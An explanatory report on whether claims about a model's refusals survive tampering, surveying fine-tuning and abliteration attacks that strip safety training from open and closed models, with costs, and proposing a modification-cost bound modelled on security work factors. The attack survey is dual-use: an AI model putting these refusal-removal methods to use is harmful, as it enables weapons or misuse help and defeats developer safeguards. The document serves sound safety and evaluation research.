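# Tamper resistance and modification cost as grounds for claims about a model's propensities

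## What is a weights-level claim about a model's propensities?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and its weights, the numbers used in those calculations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has billions of them. The developer starts with random numbers, runs a vast amount of text through the model, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Each shift is called a step. The final file of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it.

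A weights-level claim attributes a behaviour to the model's weights. Read this way, "this model refuses to help build weapons" applies to the model in the developer's own chat product, in a stranger's app and on a laptop with no network connection, because all three use the same weights.

### Fine-tuning, refusal and release

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, gives a model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small dataset chosen for a purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes training less work by freezing each large table of weights $W$ and learning a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, so the new table is $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 needs one table of 4,096 by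 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. Once the correction is added to $W$, the model has new weights, just as it would after full fine-tuning.

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests. They train the model on example refusals, such as declining to help make a nerve agent, and reward similar answers until the model also refuses harmful requests it has never seen. This creates a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, which is different from a capability. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of models towards or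 away from traits such as risk aversion. They predicted the models' success on tasks better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

Refusal training can support the claim that a model refuses to help build weapons, but not the claim that it lacks the knowledge to build them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities in place. If that is right, the weights of a model that refuses still contain the knowledge it does not give out.

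Who holds the weights file depends on how the developer releases the model. With closed weights, users exchange text with the developer's servers, and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and replace the model. With open weights, anyone can download the file and switch off any filter that came with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

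### Why a developer would want the claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the standard definition, which requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) keeps this condition for AI by including scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid, as one of a safety case's four components.

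The developer of an open-weight model can hardly specify the scope of a claim about it, because the developer does not know who will run the model, what instructions they will give it, or which tools they will connect. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes downstream safety, which engineers judge in a context of use, from upstream safety, which concerns what a model might do beyond any particular application. A weights-level claim is an upstream claim that also gives a reason for holding downstream, which is that the weights stay the same when the environment changes.

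Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety is not a property of models, and they think people believe it is because that would be convenient. This appeal is less technical. If safety were a property of models, companies could tell with confidence which models to release, and the law could hold them liable only when a model's guarantee failed. Their main example is phishing. An email that urges the reader to click a link before a deadline is ordinary, and the malice lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask about is general synthetic biology.

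That argument seriously weakens the running example, because a model could refuse every request that openly asks for help with a weapon and still answer, one at a time, innocent-looking questions that together help someone build one. But Narayanan and Kapoor exempt from their argument content that is harmful however it is used, and a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. The narrower claim "this model refuses recognisable requests for help with weapons" can still be true and worth knowing, but it describes a tendency and does not imply that the model cannot contribute to a weapon.

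Even if the weights are unchanged, the claim depends on two assumptions, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalisation and situation-generalisation. The first is that the behaviour testers saw carries over to a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds a model information and turns its output into actions such as running code. The second is that the behaviour carries over from the situations they tried to the ones that matter. A developer who has tested refusals only in a chat window therefore doesn't yet have grounds for a claim about every deployment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise questionnaire-style tests, which ask a model what it would do in a short imagined scene, and they concede that their evidence is preliminary. But they regard the assumptions, slightly adjusted, as necessary for assessing any broad propensity from a model's responses.

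### What "this model" refers to

Suppose a developer has good evidence for the claim "this model won't help with weapons." Somebody then downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, and the altered copy does help with weapons. Fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse the safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If "this model" means the weights as released, the claim is still true but doesn't cover the altered copy. If it includes altered copies that people still call by the same name, the claim is false. The evidence for such claims usually doesn't cover altered copies either. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often test only the original aligned model.

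A developer can word the claim to specify which weights it covers. The narrowest wording is "these exact weights refuse to help build weapons". Testers can examine those weights directly, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file shows whether another copy is identical. This may be most of what the developer of a closed model needs, because the developer decides which weights are used. For an open model, the claim stops applying after the first step of anyone's fine-tuning, and the concern about open models begins with such modifications.

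The European Commission's guidelines under the AI Act bear on whether a developer can call a fine-tuned copy a different model and someone else's responsibility. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains that a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Fine-tuning that strips out refusals uses far less, so the person who does it does not become the provider of a new model. The guidelines are not binding, though, and they assign regulatory obligations without defining when a modified model counts as a different one.

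At the other extreme, the claim "no modification of these weights will make the model help build weapons" is false of any model, though it would answer every question about release if it were true. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Even without an experiment, we know that someone could overwrite every number in the file with the weights of another model of the same architecture that does help, and no training method can rule that out. The developer therefore has to exclude some modifications, and the natural ones to exclude are those that cost as much as getting a harmful model some other way.

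That leads to the modification-cost bound: "no modification that requires less than a stated amount of compute, data, expertise and time will make this model help build weapons while leaving it useful". This claim covers altered copies, and it can hold even though fine-tuning works. Unlike the other two wordings, it also lets a reader compare the stated amount with what a particular attacker has. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already make a similar promise, without a number. Their mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks as an example, and must take account of how they release the model.

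The bound has its own drawbacks. It does not rule out modifications above the stated amount. It also covers every modification within that amount, including those nobody has thought of, so even a hundred failed attacks do not establish it, and one successful attack within the amount refutes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an unresolved problem how to rigorously estimate the worst behaviour a model might show under realistic tampering. A bound can also be true but worthless. Casper and colleagues note that a model might withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning when those steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

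### Who changes the weights

Hossain and colleagues define tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the internal activations it computes while running, and they separate malicious from accidental cases. The malicious case most people picture is someone who has the weights file, wants a model that will help with weapons, and can try any method. Having the file is a great advantage, but an attacker can also tamper without it, because some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that a fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service, as well as on the open Llama-2. The company running the service can see the training data and refuse the job.

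A developer's customers can weaken a model's safety training by accident. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge summaries so that it writes better ones, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), even benign and commonly used datasets can erode safety training. The hospital has no reason to test whether its summariser still refuses to discuss nerve agents, so the loss may go unnoticed. A modification-cost bound covers such accidents because it is a minimum over all modifications, including well-meant ones, but it applies only up to the stated amount. A customer who runs a long, innocent training job may exceed that amount without knowing that the bound exists, and the developer's claim then offers no assurance. Fine-tuning that does not target refusals is presumably less likely to destroy them than an attack of the same size that does,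 but that is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.

Developers also change their own models. A bound on modification cost would not have protected against OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because a developer can spend as much on changing a model as it spent making it. The product kept its name. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads the European guidelines as treating all later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model. On that reading, a model can keep its legal identity through changes that would void any claim about its exact weights. Testing again after each update helps against this source of change. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as something to write at deployment, when engineers in older industries maintain it from the start of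 development until they retire the system.

### How researchers measure the change

Most studies of tampering report four kinds of number. The harmfulness score usually comes from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1 according to how far it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. Attack success rate is a cruder measure, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), for instance, reports it for requests from a collection called BeaverTails. WMDP-Bio measures knowledge of biology that is a stepping stone to weapons. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model can do well on it while refusing every harmful request. MMLU, also multiple-choice, covers general academic and professional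 subjects. Researchers use it or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, to check that an attack has not badly damaged the model's general abilities, since a model that complies with every request but has lost those abilities is little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% of its original value. They measured this on a sample of 560 questions. When the score fell by 10% or more, so did scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79 to 89% of cases.

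## How little does it take to undo a model's safety training?

The baseline for any modification-cost bound is an ordinary model, whose developers trained it to refuse but did nothing to protect that training from later changes. Researchers have attacked such models since 2023 and published what the attacks required. Each successful attack sets an upper bound on the modification cost. If one team removed a model's refusals with ten examples, the minimum number needed is ten or possibly fewer.

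### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They used OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has about 7 billion weights. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share that got a 5 as the harmfulness rate. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 50.0%, in five training steps. Fifty examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate to 80.3%, and a hundred did not raise it further.

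Later the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked a model ten times as large in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Their budget of less than $200 covered both generating the training data and renting a single GPU. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. The altered one refused five, or 0.6%, and its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals but did not grade the answers, so the drop in refusals is weak evidence of how useful the answers were.

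In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. The earlier figure of $200 is not directly comparable, because it is an upper limit that includes making the data, while Volkov priced only the GPU time and reused thousands of examples from his group's previous work. He also counted attempts to answer harmful requests and judged the quality of those answers only by eye. His more important point may be that the attack produces a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so after one person has done the work, everybody else only has to download the file.

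In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of model size by fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They used a machine with eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The largest model did not fit their standard software, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy with separate code. They then asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and graded the answers with StrongREJECT. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the questions, and the altered models complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning hardly changed scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

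Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by WMDP-Bio accuracy to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give in practice. If the smallest and largest models both comply 95% of the time after the attack, the smallest scores $0.95 \times 0.55 \approx 0.52$ and the largest $0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 0.81$. At 5% compliance, both score below 0.05. The attack therefore yields more dangerous help from a larger model, because the larger model knows more. The product overstates how much small models can help, since a model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly and score 0.24 at 95% compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues add that it may also overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP-Bio's harmless ones. They found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models but don't claim that it holds beyond these two families.

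Their study also casts some doubt on the claim that fine-tuning attacks leave general ability untouched. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice tests, which Lermen and colleagues and Volkov relied on, did not show this loss.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

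Qi and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. So a customer with no bad intentions can remove a noticeable share of a model's refusals, though most remain. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others, in both models and with every harmless dataset. An average over all categories could therefore hide a large change in the category that a developer's claim is about.

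An attacker can undo much more safety training with harmless data by choosing the examples. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples from each of the same two collections that their method flagged as most disruptive. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.18 to 3.47 with the Alpaca examples and to 3.71 with the Dolly ones. A hundred openly harmful examples gave 3.55. A hundred harmless examples picked at random gave 1.13 and 1.21, about the same as before fine-tuning. This comparison is fairly direct evidence that, for the same amount of data, fine-tuning does far less damage when it does not target refusals.

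A company selling fine-tuning also cannot rely on screening its customers' data for harmful content. Qi and colleagues (2023) wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and that no moderation tool they tried flagged. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of 16 models with 1,000 harmless examples each, including open models and closed ones from the Gemini and GPT families.

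Guan and colleagues' attack lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 5.40 to 3.85 with the Alpaca examples and 3.48 with the Dolly ones, a loss of roughly 30 to 35%. That might well breach a utility limit like Hossain and colleagues' 10%, although theirs applies to a different test. But 100 random harmless examples lowered the score further, to 3.61 and 2.91 respectively, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on such a small dataset, whatever it contains.

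### Removing refusals without any training

Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing the weights directly. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that an attacker can do this without a training run or any examples of harmful answers. They tested the method on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen 72B rose from 8.5% to 78.0%.

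The Llama 2 models appeared much more resistant when Arditi and colleagues kept Meta's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The attack success rate for the 70-billion-parameter version was only 4.4% with that prompt, but 62.9% without it. A claim about the weights has to account for the higher figure, because anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the prompt out.

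Abliteration also harms a model's other abilities less than fine-tuning does. After Dombrowski and colleagues applied it to their Llama 3 models, the models answered trivia questions about as well as before, though the researchers could not try it on the 405-billion-parameter model. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models that lose their refusals but stay helpful, but for non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem at length before answering.

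Programmers have since packaged the technique as free software. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that Financial Times journalists used one such tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Because reporters did this, it is better evidence of how little expertise is required than a laboratory study would be. It is weak evidence of how much the model changed, because the article gives no refusal rate or score for general ability. Llama 3.3 also had weaker safeguards to begin with. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the unmodified model complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other Llama 3 models.

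The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures. An NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counts more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. Both model counts are of altered copies, and a popular model may have dozens, so they show how often people have done this, not how many original models have been altered.

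Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safety training once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz sells protection against such tampering, and he is a source for both news reports. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times much the same, and Google did not dispute it, calling abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

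The table lists what these attacks required. Their outcomes are measured on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. A blank cell means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack and model | Examples | Compute or money | Time | Expertise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | Under $0.20 | | Researchers using a commercial fine-tuning service | Harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% |
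| Qi and colleagues (2023), Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 harmful | 5 steps | | Researchers using Meta's published fine-tuning recipe | Harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 70B | Unpublished dataset | One GPU, under $200 including data | | Researchers | Refusals from 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov, Llama 3 70B | Thousands, reused | One GPU, under $2.50 | 45 minutes | Researcher using an industry-standard method | Far fewer refusals, benchmark scores nearly unchanged |
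| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion weights | 51 harmful | Eight data-centre GPUs | | Researchers, who then published the software | Compliance from under 5% for most models to as much as 95% |
| Qi and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary harmless dataset (Alpaca) | | | None aimed at safety | Harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Guan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 selected harmless | | | Researchers | Average rating from 1.18 to between 3.47 and 3.71 out of 5 |
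| Arditi and colleagues, Qwen 72B | No harmful answers | No training run | | Researchers | Attack success rate from 8.5% to 78.0% |
| The Irish Times, Llama 3.3 | | No specialist hardware | Under 10 minutes | Journalists using a free tool | Answered questions it had refused |

### Why refusal is cheap to remove

Most of what an attacker wants is already in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten short examples, none of which answered any of the 330 test requests, and the model then answered almost 90% of those requests. Ten short texts could not have taught it the answers, so it must have been able to give them before the attack. Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that WMDP-Bio scores barely change also supports this, as does the success of abliteration, which teaches the model nothing. This is the best-established explanation for why safety training takes so little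 to undo, and it agrees with Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" finding.

The ability to refuse seems to come largely from pretraining too. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B, after pretraining but before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin a sentence that way seldom go on to help, and a model trained on enough text will have learned the pattern. Safety training then adds little beyond making that kind of opening more likely.

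It is less certain whether the habit of refusing survives an attack. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example fully restored refusals in five models that had lost them, however many harmful examples the attack had used. The attack may have only suppressed the refusing behaviour, or it may have erased behaviour that is very easy to relearn. The speed of the recovery is consistent with both explanations.

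#### The first few tokens

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B began more than 96% of their answers to harmful requests with one of a few stock phrases. Their predictions differed greatly from those of the versions without safety training at the start of a harmful answer, but much less further in.

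The arithmetic shows why this would make refusals fragile. Write $x$ for a harmful request, $h_1$ for the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ for the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose that safety training lowers the probability that a model starts a harmful answer to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it continues the answer once started at 0.9. The full harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe in testing. An attacker who restores the first probability to 0.9 raises the probability of the full answer to 0.81 without changing the second. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the predictions for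 the first tokens changed most.

They also tested the explanation by repeating the attack with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens. The attack success rate ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and at 1.9% instead of 81.6% for Gemma, which is good evidence that the opening tokens matter in those two models. The penalty works as a defence only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it, so a company that sells fine-tuning can use it, but it won't stop somebody who has their own copy of the weights.

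Shallow refusals don't fully explain why safety training is so easy to undo. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer, which extended its refusals deeper into the text. When they forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer on this model, it went on to give harmful content 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it, though the attacks succeeded less often in several cases. If shallowness were the full explanation, deeper refusals should have made the model harder to break than they did.

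Safety training does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training regime that, averaged over three models, suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. This improved resistance to forced openings, which is not the same as resistance to fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues suspect that current safety training may still rely heavily on memorised sequences of tokens, and the success of their attack on 16 models is consistent with that.

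#### A direction inside the model

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A tendency in the model's behaviour can correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. For each model, Arditi and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions worked in 13 models, so it is well established that the direction controls refusal in them.

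The same result explains why the edit is so small. In low-rank adaptation terms, the edit is a rank-1 correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that takes 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a rank-16 correction.

Other researchers dispute the word "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports whole regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the models still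 refused about 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible ones. The mechanism is therefore more complex than Arditi and colleagues' title suggests, but refusals are no harder to remove, since an attacker needs only one direction that works.

Refusing also appears to be separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safety training, suppresses the refusal. If this also holds after tampering, an attacker only needs to stop the model from refusing requests it recognises as harmful, without changing how it classifies them.

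The opening-token and single-direction accounts may describe the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in the activations between the end of the request and the start of the answer, which is where an effect on the opening words would have to appear. A direction that mostly determines whether the answer starts with "I cannot" would produce both sets of results. This is a plausible guess, and one could test it by checking whether removing a single direction still stops refusals in models whose refusals depend on more than the opening words.

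## What is a work factor, and how would one be stated for model weights?

Removing the refusals from an ordinary open model takes a few dollars, or a few minutes with free software. A developer who wants to claim that a better-protected model would take more effort to alter has to state that effort in some unit and give people a reason to believe the figure. Security engineers have long rated passwords, safes and encryption this way, using evidence that ranges from simple arithmetic to a certification body's judgement.

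### How security engineers rate protections

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) borrowed the term "work factor" from physical security analysts. It means the work needed to get around a protection, which a designer should compare with a likely attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. An intruder typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days, nonstop, to try them all. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, so a password that may be adequate against the typist is useless against the computer.

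Arithmetic is enough evidence for this work factor as long as nobody has a quicker method than guessing. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many protections don't allow such a calculation, because they leave an attacker nothing to guess. Someone who wants to read a file that the computer correctly refuses to open must wait for the hardware to fail or find a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives as background to their caution that "tiger teams" of testers kept finding flaws in software systems in the early 1970s, when engineers did not yet have enough experience to estimate the effort involved. Most analysts have since accepted the work factor principle, which underlies the advice to choose complex passwords.

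A safe's rating comes from a test in which people attack it. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), usually called UL 687, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15, where TL stands for "tool" and 15 is the number of minutes. According to the manufacturer American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, two people try to break in. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it (Security Safe Store, *Burglary Rating Classification*). Their tools include picking tools, carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels and power saws (Dean Safe, *Truth About TL Ratings*). The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, not while the testers replace a broken drill bit, so a real burglary would take much longer than the rating.

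This is direct evidence, but it covers only the tools and the sides of the safe that the testers used and attacked. In a TL-15 test they attack the door and front face, while the class TL-15X6 covers the body as well. The most demanding class that UL (2009) lists, TXTL-60X6, adds torches and explosives. A failed 15-minute attack is informative partly because cutting steel is slow for everybody. It also helps that the same engineers usually do the testing, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, so they presumably know what a weak safe looks like.

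The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures the strength of encryption in bits. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* defines an algorithm with $X$ bits of security as one that takes an attacker $2^{X-1}T$ units of time to break on average, where $T$ is the time needed to test one key. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys a second would need about a week to break 80 bits, which NIST no longer considers adequate, and about five trillion years to break 128 bits.

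The formula assumes that trying every key is the best attack. NIST lowers the figure when a better attack exists. RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key to reach 128 bits of security. The figure in bits therefore measures the work required by the best known attack. NIST bases it on "currently known methods" and warns that new attacks could leave some algorithms completely insecure, and some estimates have already had to be lowered. People rely on these figures mainly because capable cryptographers have spent decades publicly looking for attacks that take less work. NIST also rates a whole system by its weakest part, so a 256-bit key sent under 128-bit encryption provides only 128 bits of security.

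The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, covers products that allow no such formula. Its evaluators rate the "attack potential" that an attacker would need. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the general factors as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a version for tamper-resistant hardware such as payment terminals. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) also counts access to sample devices, and was not yet legally binding when it was published.

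Evaluators score an attack by adding the points for developing it to the points for repeating it on another device. Suppose that developing an attack on a payment terminal takes an expert (2 points) three weeks (3), with one working sample (2) and specialised equipment (3), for a total of 10. Repeating it takes a moderately skilled person (1) a day (2), with standard equipment (2), a fully operational terminal (4) and less than an hour of access to it (1), for another 10. The combined score of 20 falls in the Enhanced-Basic band, which runs from 16 to 24.5. If this is the easiest attack, the terminal resists attackers at that level but not at the next, Moderate, which starts at 25.

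A rating like this depends on whether the evaluators found the easiest attack. IPA's *Vulnerability Assessment Guide*, from Japan's IT promotion agency, describes how they look for vulnerabilities and then test them by trying to break in. ENISA lets them estimate the effort of repeating an attack without repeating it in full. The developer can dispute the score, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators cannot agree. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, acknowledges that evaluators typically won't recognise flaws that only a very capable attacker could use. The evidence is therefore weakest for the highest ratings.

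### A bound for model weights

The modification-cost bound applies the same idea to a model. Let $w$ be the weights that a developer releases. An attack $a$ is any procedure that turns them into altered weights $a(w)$, and $c(a)$ is what it costs to carry out, in compute, data, expertise and time. Let $P$ score the unwanted propensity from 0 to 1, for example as the average harmfulness score on requests for help with weapons, and let $U$ score the model's usefulness. The developer chooses a level of the propensity to tolerate, $\varepsilon$, and a share of usefulness, $\delta$, whose loss would count as ruining the model. The bound $B$ holds if, for every attack $a$ with $c(a) \le B$,

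$$P(a(w)) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad U(a(w)) \le (1-\delta)\,U(w).$$

The modification cost is the cost of the cheapest attack that violates both conditions:

$$C^* = \min\{\,c(a) : P(a(w)) > \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ U(a(w)) > (1-\delta)\,U(w)\,\}.$$

If all costs are in one currency, the bound holds exactly when $B$ is less than $C^*$.

The definition covers every attack because the attacker acts after the developer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer has to commit to a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker then examines those weights and chooses the data, the training method and how long to train. A bound that covered only the training recipe the developer had in mind would not account for these choices. The definition includes the second condition because an attacker has little use for a ruined model,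 so a defence can work either by keeping the model from complying or by making it useless once it does.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide whether a bound is true. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached a harmfulness rate of 16.1% after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which would violate a bound with $\varepsilon$ at 0.10 but not one with $\varepsilon$ at 0.20. A bound means little without its $\varepsilon$, because a developer could make a model look more resistant by choosing a larger one.

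The usefulness test matters in the same way. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon may not care that fine-tuning made the model worse at trivia. If $U$ is a trivia score, the developer might count an attack as a failure even though it produced the model the attacker wanted. A better test would measure the abilities that matter for the harm in question, and a cautious developer would count an attack as successful if the model passed any reasonable usefulness test.

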